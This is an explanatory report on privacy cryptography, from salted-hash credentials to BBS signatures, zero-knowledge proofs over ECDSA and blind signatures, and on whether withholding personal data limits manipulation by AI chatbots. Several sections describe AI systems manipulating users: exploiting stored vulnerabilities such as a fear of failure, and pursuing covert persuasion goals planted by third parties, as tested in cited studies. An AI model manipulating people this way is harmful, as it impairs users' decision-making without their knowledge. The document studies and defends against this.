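# Can Selective Disclosure Cryptography Keep Personal Data from Manipulative AI Systems?

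## What is proposed and which personal data it covers

Selective disclosure cryptography is a family of methods that let a person prove one fact from an official record without handing over the record. Someone who shows a driving licence to buy wine also shows her name, address and exact date of birth. With selective disclosure, her phone can instead send a proof that she is over 18, which the seller can check and which contains nothing else about her. The idea goes back to the cryptographer David Chaum. Researchers have built prototypes for around 25 years, but few have reached ordinary users, according to *Digital identity wallets* (2025), a guide from the European Data Protection Supervisor, the privacy authority for the EU's own institutions. The argument for applying these methods to AI is that chatbots can persuade people, persuasion may work better with facts about the person, and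 a chatbot cannot use facts that never reach it.

### One proof and an hour of talk

If a person proves to a chatbot service that she is over 18 and then talks to it for an hour, what does the company know about her at the end?

OpenAI currently runs ChatGPT's age check through Persona, a separate verification company. Depending on the country, she takes a live selfie, uploads a photo of a government ID, or does both. OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT* states that Persona deletes these within seven days and that OpenAI never receives them. OpenAI does receive her date of birth or an estimate of her age. In some places, users must pass the check or risk losing access, and OpenAI's *Why am I being asked to verify my age?* gives Italy as an example. Anthropic also uses Persona to verify some users of its chatbot Claude. It requires a physical ID, and Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*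 rules out digital IDs such as mobile driving licences.

An attribute proof shows that a signed record meets a condition, such as "over 18", without revealing the record. If one replaced that check, nobody at the company or at Persona would look at her passport or face, and the company would learn that she meets the age condition but not her date of birth. It would still have any name, email address and payment card she gave for the account, her phone's network address, and everything she said in an hour of conversation. She may have asked about a custody dispute, complained about her manager and revealed whom she votes for. ChatGPT may have saved some of this for later conversations.

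Even the user's age is not well hidden. For unverified accounts, OpenAI estimates whether the user is under 18 from signals such as general conversation topics, the times of day the account is used and how long it has existed. The company promises to stop once a user has verified, but this is a policy that cryptography does not enforce.

### Persuasion, manipulation and personalisation

Whether withholding data would help depends on what "manipulative" means. El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, use "persuasion" for any influence on a person's beliefs or actions that the person could, at least in theory, resist. It includes rational persuasion, which relies on relevant facts, sound reasons and trustworthy evidence, and manipulation, which exploits cognitive biases and mental shortcuts, or misrepresents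 information, in ways likely to impair the person's decision-making. Deception, which plants a false belief, is a special case of manipulation. They concede that rational persuasion and manipulation are hard to separate in practice, giving the example of a fitness coach who cites the proven health benefits of exercise but also shames the client's body.

Researchers can measure persuasion fairly easily by asking people what they believe before and after they talk to a chatbot, then comparing the shift with that of a control group. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) did this with a scale from 0 to 100 in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*. But researchers cannot tell from the shift alone whether facts or tricks caused it, so the paper calls its outcome measure "persuasive efficacy" rather than manipulation. The team had to count manipulative cues in the chatbot's messages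 separately, and the counts did not consistently predict how many people changed their minds.

*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) splits manipulation into four elements (incentives, intent, covertness and harm) and finds problems with each. Researchers have no agreed test for intent in an AI system. It is unclear what a person must be unaware of for influence to count as covert: how the system decides, how its developers trained it, or that it is operating at all. Judging harm requires guessing what the person would otherwise have believed and making a value judgement about which belief is better. Checking for lies is not enough to identify manipulation either, since someone who wants to keep a traveller off a plane can tell her about real recent crashes.

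Researchers also cannot just ask the targets. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) describes the most effective manipulation as working on people who do not fully realise how or why their judgement is shifting. Akbulut and colleagues point out that Article 5 of the EU's AI Act bans subliminal techniques and the exploitation of vulnerabilities only when they cause or are likely to cause significant harm. An enforcer would therefore have to show actual or likely harm as well as the technique.

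Personalised persuasion adapts its content to data about the person it addresses. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026), for example, tailored messages to age, gender, education, ethnicity, employment status, political orientation and a value that each participant described in their own words. A digital credential could certify a person's age and perhaps their diploma, but no public office certifies their politics or what they care about most. The sharper warnings concern this second kind of data. The risk described in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) is a model that understands someone's values, biases and emotional vulnerabilities.

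Personalised persuasion and manipulation overlap, but each can occur without the other. A medical chatbot that takes a patient's kidney disease into account when explaining a drug's risks is personalising its explanation, and may be entirely honest. A booking site can use a false countdown timer to manipulate visitors it knows nothing about. Withholding personal data can therefore prevent only the manipulation that depends on it, and would also prevent some honest personalisation.

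### Issuer, holder and verifier

Three parties take part in a proof. The issuer, say a ministry, signs a credential containing attributes, which are single facts such as a date of birth or a nationality. The holder keeps the credential, usually in a wallet app on her phone. The verifier, here the chatbot company, checks it. EU texts call the verifier the "relying party".

Selective disclosure means that the holder shows some attributes and keeps the rest hidden. Whether anyone can track where she uses her credential is a separate question. Suppose she proves her age to a chatbot on Monday and to a wine shop on Friday. The proofs are unlinkable if the two companies cannot tell, even by comparing their records, that the same person visited both. They are also untraceable if the ministry cannot find out where she used her credential, even when the chatbot company hands over its records.

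An anonymous credential provides all of these properties, but plain selective disclosure may not. The Technical Architecture Group of the W3C, the body that sets web standards, warns in *Preventing Abuse of Digital Credentials* (2025) that some selective disclosure formats always remain traceable with the issuer's help. Bormann and Lehmann (2026) argue in *SoK*, an overview of the field, that current proposals for identity wallets, which build on conventional digital signatures, would benefit greatly from anonymous credentials. Even then, "anonymous" describes only the proof. Whether the person stays anonymous depends on the wider context, as the EDPS notes, and here that includes everything she types.

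The same techniques can replace the user account. The EDPS calls the principle "authorisation without identification" and gives the example of a theatre ticket, where the usher needs to know that the ticket is valid but doesn't need the holder's name. Anonymous access to a chatbot would work the same way, using a token that proves the user's right to use the service without revealing who they are.

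### Five routes to personal data

Personal data can reach an AI system by five routes, and the two tools cover different ones.

| Route | Examples | Does an attribute proof close it? | Does anonymous access close it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents and attributes shown on request | ID photo, date of birth, nationality | Yes, if the service accepts the minimum | No; a demand for ID would undo the anonymity |
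| Account, payment and device records | Name, email, card, IP address | No | Name and card, yes; IP address and device, no |
| Data bought or shared | Purchases, address books, data brokers' profiles | No | In part: the data exist but are harder to match |
| The conversation | Worries, opinions, writing style | No | No |
| Stored memory of earlier conversations | Notes on the user's life and plans | No | Yes, if nothing links the sessions |

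The "if" in the top row matters because an attribute proof lets the holder prove only that they are "over 18", but does not stop the service from asking for more. The EFF, a US digital rights group, makes this complaint about zero-knowledge proofs, which let someone prove a statement without revealing anything beyond its truth. These proofs do not limit what a verifier requests or how often, and they do not stop a website from collecting an IP address or device details during the same visit.

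Those records are routine. ConductAtlas, a service that monitors the terms of online platforms, quotes OpenAI's policy as covering names, contact information, payment cards and transaction history, along with whatever users type or upload. According to OpenAI's *Privacy Policy* (2026), the log data that browsers send also include the IP address and browser type. Anonymous access would remove the name and the card from these records. To hide the IP address, the user would need a separate tool that routes her traffic through someone else's server.

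Data from other sources have become more relevant since OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in February 2026. Its US privacy policy of April 30 stated for the first time that the company receives purchase data from advertisers, as PPC Land reported in *OpenAI's privacy policy now lets advertisers send purchase data* (2026). OpenAI has since replaced it with the *US privacy policy* (2026) of September 10. According to ConductAtlas' *OpenAI privacy policy*, the newer version provides for personalised advertising on some plans and for keeping information from address books that users connect, including details of people who have never used OpenAI's services. Cryptographic proofs that a person makes about herself cannot stop a friend from uploading her phone number.

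Anonymous access helps indirectly here. A persuader can use a purchase history only if something links it to the person in the chat, typically an email address, a card or a device. Without an account, the email address and card no longer provide that link. The records still exist, however, and the EFF is right that zero-knowledge proofs do little about the profiles that data brokers already hold.

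Chatbots with stored memory can keep personal data after a conversation ends. Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, examined 2,050 memory entries from the ChatGPT histories of 80 users, who had requested their own data under EU law and donated them. ChatGPT had created 96 percent of the entries without an explicit request, although this figure rests on a search for words such as "remember" and "save", which would miss requests phrased differently. About 28 percent of the entries contained personal data in the legal sense, and 52 percent contained psychological information. One entry recorded a fear of failure in major career decisions, which would be more useful to a manipulator than anything on a driving licence. Each user had at least 100 conversations, so newer users probably have less stored about them.

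If every session began with a fresh, unlinkable token, the company would have no account to attach such notes to. The user would have to explain herself again each time, and some people value the memory because it spares them that. Within a single session, neither tool keeps the user's words from the model, because it must receive them to answer.

### Where the AI system stands

So far the chatbot company has been the verifier, and the proof limits what its own check collects. But an AI persuader may work for a third party, such as an advertiser or a political campaign, that never checks a credential. Akbulut and colleagues tested a similar arrangement, in which the model received a covert goal in its instructions and pursued it in what looked like an ordinary chat. When the persuader works for a third party, an attribute proof helps only if that party would otherwise have obtained the data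 the proof withheld. One company can also have both roles, as OpenAI does when it checks ages and carries advertising in the same product.

When the AI is the user's own agent, booking her travel or filling in her forms, it sits on the holder's side of the proof. A shop may learn only that she is over 18, while the agent has access to her calendar, her mail and possibly the wallet. In July, Anthropic (2026) revised its consumer privacy policy for this kind of use, adding details of what third parties receive when a user connects an app to Claude and what Anthropic receives in return. The W3C TAG expects the wallet app to show its user what a site is requesting and to guide her choice, but calls that role untried on the web. An AI agent that took over this role would have access to the data it was supposed to protect.

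Four views compete over whether selective disclosure would do much against manipulation, and a person could consistently hold more than one of them:

1. Withholding personal data limits manipulation, because a system that lacks a person's traits and weaknesses cannot aim at them.
2. Required proofs increase identification, because sites will ask for credentials more often once showing them is easy.
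3. Personal data is not the main source of persuasive power, which comes mostly from things like the amount of factual material in a chatbot's answers.
4. Conversation gives away enough anyway, because a chatbot can adapt to each reply as it arrives.

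## How the proofs work and what the verifier still learns

Withholding data might limit manipulation, but only if the proof actually keeps that data from the verifier. Proof methods differ in how much they leak, and the one closest to everyday use leaks the most.

Take a credential with four attributes, which a ministry has issued to a woman called Alice:

- name: Alice Weber
- date of birth: 14 March 2002
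- address: Lindenstrasse 8, Freiburg
- over 18: yes

The ministry signs this file with a private key that only it holds, and publishes a matching public key. Anyone can use the public key to check that the signature belongs to exactly this file. If Alice deletes her address or changes a single letter in the file before sending it, the check fails. So with a plain signature, she can show everything or nothing. Selective disclosure needs a way to leave lines out without invalidating the signature.

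### Salted hashes

The simplest way is for the ministry to sign fingerprints of the attributes instead of the attributes themselves. SD-JWT and mdoc, the ISO format for mobile driving licences, both work this way. *Selective Disclosure for JSON Web Tokens* (Fett, Yasuda and Campbell, 2025) sets out SD-JWT as an internet standard. The fingerprints come from a hash function such as SHA-256, which turns any text into a 256-bit number. The same text always gives the same number, but nobody can feasibly work back from the number to the text.

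1. For each attribute, the ministry picks a long random string, called a salt. It hashes the salt, the attribute's name and its value together to get a digest.
2. It writes the four digests into a file, adds the validity dates and a public key belonging to Alice's phone, and signs the file.
3. It sends Alice the signed file, along with the four salts and values.
4. To prove her age, Alice sends the chatbot company the whole signed file, plus the salt and value for "over 18" only.
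5. The company hashes what she sent, finds the same digest in the file and checks the ministry's signature. The other three digests are just numbers to it.
6. Alice's phone also signs a random number that the company has just made up, using a private key stored in the phone's secure chip. This shows that nobody has copied the credential to another device.

Without the salts, the company could use a laptop to hash every possible date of birth (about 36,500 for the past century) and instantly find the one that matched a digest in the file.

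In the standard Fett and colleagues define, the phone's signature in step 6 is optional, and the issuer decides which attributes the holder can hide and which are always visible. Even the number of digests can reveal information about the holder, for instance if only people with a disability have a fifth one, so the issuer may add decoy digests.

Salted hashes let a holder reveal or hide each line of a credential, but not prove something calculated from a hidden line. Alice can prove that she is over 18 without revealing her date of birth only because the ministry included an "over 18" line. If a site wanted proof that she was over 21 and the credential had no line for that, she would have to reveal her date of birth.

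The larger weakness is that Alice's visits can be linked. The chatbot company receives the signed file on Monday, and the wine shop receives the same file on Friday, with the same signature, digests and phone key. Any one of these is enough to match the two visits. Babel and Sedlmeir (2023), in *Bringing data minimization to digital wallets at scale with general-purpose zero-knowledge proofs*, treat the signature as a "super cookie", after the small files that websites use to recognise returning visitors. Microsoft's *Crescent library brings privacy to digital identity systems* warns that such hidden identifiers can link people's separate activities into detailed profiles.

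A match alone does not reveal a name. But if Alice has used the same credential to open a bank account, where she had to show her name, anyone who obtains the bank's record can attach her name to all the other visits.

Wallets can reduce the problem by using single-use copies of the credential, each with its own signature and phone key, so the two companies have nothing to match. But the ministry made every copy and can recognise any that a company passes back. In slides for a cryptography workshop, Lehmann marks protection against an issuer and a verifier working together as "impossible" for this approach.

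### Signatures built for anonymous use

Chaum warned in 1985 that linkable identification could lead to marketing profiles of individuals "being used to manipulate public opinion and elections" (quoted in Babel and Sedlmeir). He proposed unlinkable credentials as a remedy.

*Anonymous Credentials from ECDSA* (Frigo and shelat, 2024) traces the slow search for a practical version. The early schemes all restricted how people could use their credentials. In 1999 Stefan Brands introduced a selective disclosure system that became the basis of U-Prove, but two uses of the same U-Prove credential are linkable. Jan Camenisch and Anna Lysyanskaya removed that restriction in 2001 with a credential that its holder could show any number of times without linking the uses. They identified the main requirement as a signature whose owner could efficiently prove that she had it without showing it.

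Camenisch-Lysyanskaya signatures were the first to do this well. They were originally based on the same arithmetic as RSA, a long-established signature method. BBS, named after Dan Boneh, Xavier Boyen and Hovav Shacham, does the same with elliptic curves and is much faster. It works in a group, which here means a number system where anyone can raise an element to a power but nobody can feasibly recover the power from the result.

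To sign Alice's credential, the ministry first turns her four attributes into numbers $m_1$ to $m_4$. Everyone knows the group elements $g$ and $h_1$ to $h_4$, while only the ministry knows its private key $x$. The ministry combines the attributes into a single element:

$$B = g \cdot h_1^{m_1} \cdot h_2^{m_2} \cdot h_3^{m_3} \cdot h_4^{m_4}$$

It then picks a random number $e$ and computes $A = B^{1/(x+e)}$, which nobody can do without knowing $x$. The signature is the pair $(A, e)$.

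When Alice wants to prove her age, her phone picks a fresh random number $r$ and sends two disguised values, $A' = A^r$ and $\bar{A} = B^r \cdot A'^{-e}$. It never sends $A$ itself. If the signature is genuine, $\bar{A}$ equals $A'$ raised to the power $x$. The company can check this from the ministry's public key using a pairing, an operation on elliptic curves. Alice reveals $m_4$, the "over 18" entry, and proves that she knows values of $e$, $r$ and the three hidden attributes that satisfy the formula for $\bar{A}$.

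She can prove that she knows a number without revealing it. In the simplest case, she has one number $m$, and the public value is $M = h^m$. She picks a random $k$ and sends $T = h^k$. The company replies with a random challenge $c$. She answers with $s = k + cm$, and the company checks that $h^s = T \cdot M^c$. The answer reveals nothing about $m$, because the random $k$ masks it. But anyone able to answer two different challenges for the same $T$ could calculate $m$ from the two answers, so she must know it. In practice, the phone usually generates the challenge by hashing its first message together with a random number from the company, so it can send the proof as one message.

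Because $r$ and $k$ are new each time, Monday's proof and Friday's proof share nothing except the revealed attribute. Even the ministry cannot recognise its own signature. For every credential with the same revealed attribute, some value of $r$ would have produced the $A'$ that the company received, so $A'$ fits all of them equally well. This holds however much computing power the ministry has. For this reason, *Enabling Anonymous Credentials for Digital Identity Wallets* (Bormann and Lehmann, 2026) describes current schemes as having post-quantum privacy but only classical soundness. A future quantum computer could forge credentials, but it could not identify the people behind old proofs.

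BBS is also fast. Frigo and shelat measured about 10 milliseconds on a server processor to produce a proof that reveals three of a credential's 100 attributes, although their test left out tasks such as checking the expiry date. If the issuer of a credential also checks it, as a chatbot company could with its own access tokens, it can use a related family called keyed-verification credentials. Orrù (2024), in *Revisiting Keyed-Verification Anonymous Credentials*, counts these among the most efficient tools for anonymous authentication.

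BBS is hard to deploy because existing hardware doesn't support it. If nobody can trace a credential, Alice could copy hers for a thousand teenagers and nobody could tell which credential they were using. Issuers therefore want to tie each credential to one phone's secure chip, but those chips support only older signature methods, chiefly ECDSA (the Elliptic Curve Digital Signature Algorithm), and cannot do the arithmetic BBS requires. The equipment many governments use to sign credentials has the same limitation. From informal interviews, Frigo and shelat concluded that these organisations were unwilling or unable to pay to replace it.

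### Proofs about ordinary signatures

The remaining approach uses existing equipment. The ministry issues an ordinary credential with salted hashes and an ECDSA signature. Alice's phone doesn't send the credential to the company, only a proof that it would pass all of the company's checks. Paquin (2024), one of the designers of Microsoft's Crescent library, presents this as the alternative to new signature schemes, which require changes from standards bodies, issuers and software platforms.

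Researchers had known for years that this was possible, but it was very slow. Frigo and shelat report that a 2015 system took 54 to 108 seconds to prove a simple age condition over an RSA signature, and that a 2016 system took up to 160 seconds. The idea became practical at the end of 2024 with Crescent and their own scheme, which Google's Longfellow library implements.

In the scheme, Alice's phone and the company share some public input:

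- the ministry's public key
- the attribute's name, "over 18"
- its value, "yes"
- a record of this session, including the company's random number
- the current time

The private input stays on her phone. It consists of the signed file, the ministry's signature, the salt for the "over 18" entry, the phone's public key and a fresh signature from the phone's secure chip. The phone then proves that its private input meets all of these conditions together:

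1. The ministry's signature is valid for the hash of the file.
2. The file contains a digest that matches "over 18: yes" and the hidden salt.
3. The current time falls between the file's start and end dates.
4. The file contains a phone key, and the fresh signature on this session is valid under that key.

The company learns that all four conditions hold and nothing else about the file. It never sees the signature, the digests, the phone key or the exact dates, which are the values that gave Alice away under plain salted hashes. *ANNEX B* of the EU's age verification specification sets out nearly the same inputs and conditions for its own proof-of-age credential, and adds that the issuer does not need to know the scheme is in use.

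To prove such a statement, the phone writes the checks as a long series of additions and multiplications, called a circuit. Proving every step directly would take too long, so Frigo and shelat combine two techniques. One is sumcheck, a protocol from the early 1990s. It lets a prover convince a checker that a polynomial in $v$ variables, summed over all $2^v$ combinations of zeros and ones, equals a claimed total, without the checker redoing the sum. In each of $v$ rounds, the prover sends a short polynomial in one variable, and the checker replies with a random number to substitute for that variable. At the end, the checker evaluates the original polynomial at a single random point. The checker accepts a false total with probability at most $vd/|F|$, where $d$ is the highest power of any variable and $|F|$ is the number of elements in the number system, and this probability is negligible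 when there are $2^{128}$ elements.

Sumcheck is quick, but its messages would reveal information about the credential, so the phone sends only sealed versions of them, called commitments. It then uses the other technique, a proof system called Ligero, to show that the sealed messages would have passed every check. Ligero keeps its input secret but is slow on large computations. Here it processes only the short list of sumcheck messages. In the two researchers' tests on hashing, the combination ran about 20 times as fast as Ligero alone.

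On a Pixel 6 Pro, generating the complete proof that someone is over 18, from a credential of up to 2,231 bytes, took 1.17 seconds, and checking it took 0.68 seconds. Most of the computation was hashing the credential file. A proof about a single ECDSA signature took 80 milliseconds on the phone, and using a stripped-down 183-byte credential cut the time for the whole proof to 0.47 seconds. A smaller credential format would therefore speed up the proof more than a better way of handling the signature.

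When a credential arrives, Crescent instead has the phone make one slow proof that it is valid, then disguise that proof afresh for each use. On a workstation, the slow step took about 20 seconds for a credential in the SD-JWT format and 140 seconds for a mobile driving licence, but the wallet can run it in the background. Each use then takes about a second. But Crescent needs a trusted setup, in which someone generates public parameters, up to a gigabyte in size, from secret random numbers. Anyone who kept those numbers could forge proofs. Frigo and shelat avoided this because they thought it unrealistic to get every issuer, company and user to trust the same setup.

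### How they compare

| | Salted hashes (SD-JWT, mdoc) | BBS signatures | Proofs over ECDSA (Longfellow, Crescent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selective disclosure | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Unlinkability | Only with single-use copies | Yes | Yes |
| Untraceability | No | Yes | Yes |
| Fit with phone hardware | Good | Poor, unless the phone adds a proof about an ECDSA signature | Good |
| Standardisation | Complete for both formats | In progress | In progress |
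| Proving time | No proof needed | About 10 ms on a server | Longfellow: 1.2 s on a phone. Crescent: 20 s or more once, then about 1 s |

The EU specification compared five schemes: BBS+, a close relative of BBS; two variants of BBS+, adapted to ECDSA or to ordinary elliptic curves; Frigo and shelat's scheme; and Crescent. *ANNEX B* sets four requirements. A scheme should work with the ECDSA keys in existing phones, use peer-reviewed and preferably standardised methods, disrupt existing systems as little as possible, and, optionally, hide the credential's validity period. Plain BBS+ doesn't work with those phone keys. The two variants do, but all three fail the requirement to limit disruption. Frigo and shelat's scheme and Crescent meet every requirement except the one on peer review and standards, which each meets only in part. The annex calls Frigo and shelat's scheme the most promising.

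That verdict is about getting to market quickly, the reason the annex gives for keeping disruption so low. It does not mean the scheme hides more than BBS does. *So Many Anonymous Credentials, So Little Adoption* (Moro, 2026) gives BBS-type signatures and proofs over existing credentials the same top score for privacy, and gives salted hashes a low-to-medium score.

Opinions differ more on how much work the proofs demand of a phone. Moro describes the computation as a severe burden that could spoil the user's experience. That is hard to reconcile with the 1.17 seconds Frigo and shelat measured on a phone from 2021, although they used the phone's fastest core and kept the test short enough to avoid overheating. A cheap or old phone would be slower. Bormann and Lehmann suggest that the ministry could sign with BBS while the phone still signs with ECDSA. By their rough estimate, the proof would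 then take about 400 milliseconds and could be as small as 1.5 kilobytes, compared with about 300 kilobytes for a proof over two ECDSA signatures.

Slides about Longfellow for a 2026 meeting of the IETF, which sets internet standards, nonetheless rule out the BBS family because of phone hardware and the need to support existing credentials. The mixed design largely solves the phone problem but not the problem of existing credentials, since ministries would still have to change how they sign. The slides also report that the EU, Apple and Google would rather not deploy new elliptic-curve schemes that a quantum computer could break. Longfellow's proofs avoid this weakness because they rely on hash functions, but a quantum computer could still break the ECDSA signatures inside them, so issuers will eventually have to replace those signatures.

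According to Bormann and Lehmann, the European standards body ETSI is standardising both BBS-based and circuit-based proofs. Google published its code as open source in July 2025 (Stapelberg, 2025, *Opening up ‘Zero-Knowledge Proof’ technology to promote privacy in age assurance*). ISRG, a US non-profit that runs widely used internet security services, is working with Longfellow's inventors on a specification and writing a separate implementation.

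The code may also contain errors. In *The limits of zero-knowledge for age-verification*, Celi, Den Hartog and Haddadi consider many of the zero-knowledge proposals fragile, and question whether they are sound and whether their parts stay secure when combined. A soundness flaw would let someone pass the check without a valid credential, which would be bad for age verification but would not expose Alice's data. The bugs that threaten her privacy are those that leak hidden values into the proof.

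### Counting what a proof gives away

Bits measure how much a revealed fact narrows down who someone is. Learning a fact that is true of a share $p$ of the population gives $-\log_2 p$ bits. One bit halves the number of possible people, and two bits cut it to a quarter. Singling out one person among 450 million, roughly the population of the EU, takes $\log_2 450{,}000{,}000$, or about 28.7 bits.

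If 82 percent of people are adults, proof that Alice is over 18 reveals about 0.3 bits of information about her identity and leaves 369 million people she could be. Her full date of birth reveals about 15 bits, assuming birthdays are spread evenly over 90 years, and leaves fewer than 14,000. A service that accepts the proof instead of the date goes without nearly all of that information.

The privacy gain shrinks when a person proves many facts and someone can link the proofs. Suppose Alice, a nurse, deals with five services that each ask for one modest fact. The shares below are round figures for illustration, and each applies to the people remaining after the rows above it.

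| Service | What Alice proves | Share of those left | Bits | People left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | Over 18 | 82% | 0.3 | 369 million |
| Streaming site | Lives in Germany | 18.5% | 2.4 | 68 million |
| Rail company | Under 26 | 1 in 10 | 3.3 | 6.8 million |
| City library | Lives in Freiburg | 1 in 350 | 8.5 | 19,500 |
| Uniform shop | Registered nurse | 1 in 100 | 6.6 | 195 |

Together, the five proofs give about 21 bits of information. None of the services asked for a name, an address or a date of birth, but their combined proofs narrow 450 million people down to about 195. Her first name or her hospital would then probably be enough to identify her. If nobody can link the proofs, each service sees only its own row. The library's proof alone, for example, leaves about 240,000 people.

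This arithmetic hardly matters for a reused salted-hash credential, because the signature already distinguishes Alice's copy from everyone else's. BBS and Longfellow proofs contain no such identifier, but the attributes Alice reveals can serve as one, which is why Babel and Sedlmeir limit their claim of unlinkability. If two companies both require her full date of birth and home address, they can match her records with great confidence, however good the cryptography is.

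An "over 18" proof can also reveal more than 0.3 bits. In Frigo and shelat's scheme, the company needs the issuer's public key to check the proof. If each country signs with its own key, the company learns which country issued the credential. This adds about 2.4 bits for a German credential and nearly 10 for one from Malta, which has just over half a million people. Frigo and shelat describe an extension that would hide the issuer within an approved list, but they had not yet measured its computational overhead.

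Dates inside the credential can reveal even more. The sample mdoc in their paper is valid for 30 days and records the start time to the second. If people received their credentials evenly over a month, that start time would reveal about 21 bits of identifying information, as much as all five proofs in the table combined. With salted hashes, the company sees the start time. *ANNEX B* warns that a finely graded validity period can be used for tracking. Longfellow and Crescent can hide the exact time, and an issuer using any format can round it off.

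A site may learn more about a child who cannot pass the check than it learned about Alice. If it assumes that everyone without a proof is a minor, it places them in the remaining 18 percent of the population, which gives it about 2.5 bits of information about each of them. That assumption will be wrong for adults who have no wallet or refuse to use one.

### What stays in view

These figures describe only the proof. The verifier also sees the IP address and device details sent with it, whichever of the three methods the wallet uses, and a home IP address may be enough to link every visit from one household.

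Timing can also link a proof to a person. If Alice's wallet fetches a fresh credential from the ministry at 21:04 and a chatbot company receives a proof a few seconds later, the ministry and the company could guess that they were dealing with the same person, even though the proof itself is untraceable. A wallet can avoid this by fetching its credentials well in advance.

The company also knows that someone requested access and which service they wanted to use. For a general chatbot, this reveals little about the person. For a service for people in debt or people trying to stop gambling, it may reveal the visitor's weakness, which is most of what a manipulator would want to know, even if the attribute proof confirms only that the visitor is an adult.

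A government backs anything Alice proves. *ANNEX B* notes that any third party can verify the proof from the public inputs, so a company could pass it on to a data broker as a certified fact, which is worth more than an age typed into a form. Babel and Sedlmeir discuss "designated verifier" proofs, which convince only the company they were made for, so a broker would have to trust the company's claim.

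The proof is finished before the conversation starts. Alice's phone can take a second to compute a proof that hides her date of birth, and she can then reveal it by typing "I turn 25 on 14 March" while asking for help with a party invitation.

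## The case for withholding data from AI persuaders

A company cannot misuse a record that it never received. If Alice proves that she is over 18 without sending her passport, the chatbot company has no passport scan to feed to a model, sell to an advertiser, lose to a hacker or hand to a court. This holds even if the company lied about its intentions or a less scrupulous owner buys it next year. Supporters of selective disclosure start from this argument, and many also want to hide users' identities from the company, because the proof does not limit what Alice reveals when she types afterwards.

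### Promises and missing records

Under the data minimisation principle in the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, companies may already collect and process only the personal data they need for a stated purpose. The AI Act separately bans companies from using certain harmful manipulative techniques on people.

Both rules depend on someone catching the company when it breaks them. The company first decides for itself which data it "needs", and if it sells personalised advice, it can argue that it needs a great deal. A regulator may disagree, but may not find out until the company has had the data for years. Manipulation is even harder to catch, because the people it works on may not notice it. With an attribute proof, the company does not get Alice's date of birth, so nobody has to find out what the company did with it.

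Even a company that intends to keep its promise can lose control of the data. Loeb & Loeb's *Defending Human Agency in the Age of Agentic AI* (2026), an essay from an American law firm, argues that such assurances "fail under subpoenas, breaches or regulatory compulsion". It proposes making records that tie people to their chats technically infeasible. *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity From LLM Providers?* (Pham, Sheils and colleagues, 2026) quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, acknowledging that if a user's most sensitive conversations mattered in a lawsuit, "we could be required to produce that". Loeb & Loeb overstates the risk when it calls it inevitable that someone will subpoena or sell the records. A company that deletes its chats within days has little to hand over, although its users cannot check that it does.

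The law can do things that proofs cannot. It can require a site to accept an "over 18" proof instead of a passport. It covers the data that advertisers and brokers already hold, and it gave the volunteers in Dash and colleagues' study the right to see what ChatGPT had stored about them. The AI Act's ban can also apply to a trick that uses no personal data. A sensible case for proofs therefore treats them as a way to enforce data minimisation, not as a replacement for it. In *Could ChatGPT Convince You to Buy Something?*, Schneier and Sanders (2026) say that AI companies will have to keep their privacy commitments "consistently and verifiably" if they want people to trust them. A proof makes one commitment verifiable, because Alice's phone controls what it sends.

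The company that runs the age checks may serve hundreds of sites, so it could still see which ones each person visits. Persona's *Double-Blind Verification* (2026) describes Relay, a system meant to prevent this. Persona says it can bill for each check but cannot tell which site used it.

### Separating the person from the conversation

A persuader would get more from an hour of Alice's conversation than from her date of birth. With anonymous access, the company can still read the conversation but can't tell whose it is. Ken Liu of Stanford and Erik Chi of the University of Michigan, doctoral students who created the Open Anonymity Project, argue for anonymous access in a May 2026 interview on the podcast The Brave Technologist, *Your AI Chats Aren't Private (And How "Unlinkable Inference" Can Help)*.

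Liu and Chi point out that an AI company can sort the prompts it receives by person, using the account, time and device details that arrive with each one. Chi expects people to reach most of the internet through an AI assistant before long. The company behind the assistant could then decide what to show each user and what to hide, and having so much information about them would give it "tremendous power to influence every individual in a lot of ways".

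Neither Chi nor Liu is satisfied with the privacy modes that chatbots already offer. Chi calls ChatGPT's version "completely a scam". Liu, more carefully, calls it a feature of the interface. The chat disappears from the user's history but still reaches OpenAI under her account, so she still has to rely on a promise.

Anonymity helps more when a question doesn't reveal who asked it. Liu's example is someone asking where to get antidepressants in Palo Alto. Many people could ask that, and it becomes sensitive only when the company knows who did. But if a user pastes in her CV and then starts an hour of therapy, the text itself identifies her. Liu accepts that anonymous access does not solve this problem and that other tools are needed.

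A company can manipulate Alice without knowing her name if it can tell that the same person wrote a hundred chats. If she mentioned a fear of failure in March, the company's AI can exploit it in April as long as it recognises her as the same person. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the blockchain Ethereum, argues in *My self-sovereign / local / private / secure LLM setup, April 2026* (2026) that de-anonymisation has become so easy that people need to unlink each query from every other. Unlinking queries is the strongest part of the case for withholding data as a defence against manipulation, because a company that cannot recognise Alice cannot find out which approach worked on her last time or wear her down over several months.

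### Signing without seeing

An anonymous service still has to keep out people who have not paid. In the early 1980s, Chaum proposed blind signatures to solve this problem. The issuer signs a customer's token without seeing it, so no one can tell whose token it is when the customer later spends it.

In a toy version, the issuer's public key is $n = 55$ and $e = 3$, and its private key is $d = 27$. Every result is a remainder after division by 55, so 72 becomes 17. The issuer signs a number by raising it to the power 27. Anyone can check the signature by cubing the signature, which should give the original number.

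1. Alice's device picks 9 as the token's serial number and 2 as a secret blinding factor.
2. It multiplies 9 by $2^3$, which gives 72, or 17. It sends the 17 to the issuer.
3. The issuer charges Alice for one token, calculates $17^{27}$, which comes to 8, and returns the 8.
4. The device divides 8 by the blinding factor and gets 4. This is the issuer's signature on 9, although the issuer has never seen either number.
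5. Later, without logging in, Alice sends the service the pair 9 and 4. The service calculates $4^3 = 64$, or 9, and accepts the token.

The division works because signing undoes cubing. The blinding factor went in as $2^3$ and came out as 2, so dividing by 2 removes it.

The issuer remembers giving Alice an 8 in return for a 17, but when the pair 9 and 4 turns up, that record can't show whether the token is hers. The pair 27 and 3 is also a valid token, since $3^3 = 27$. If Alice had chosen 27 as her serial number and 21 as her blinding factor, she would have sent the same 17 and received the same 8. For every token and every signing session, there is a blinding factor that connects the two, so even unlimited computing power would not help the issuer work out whose token it is.

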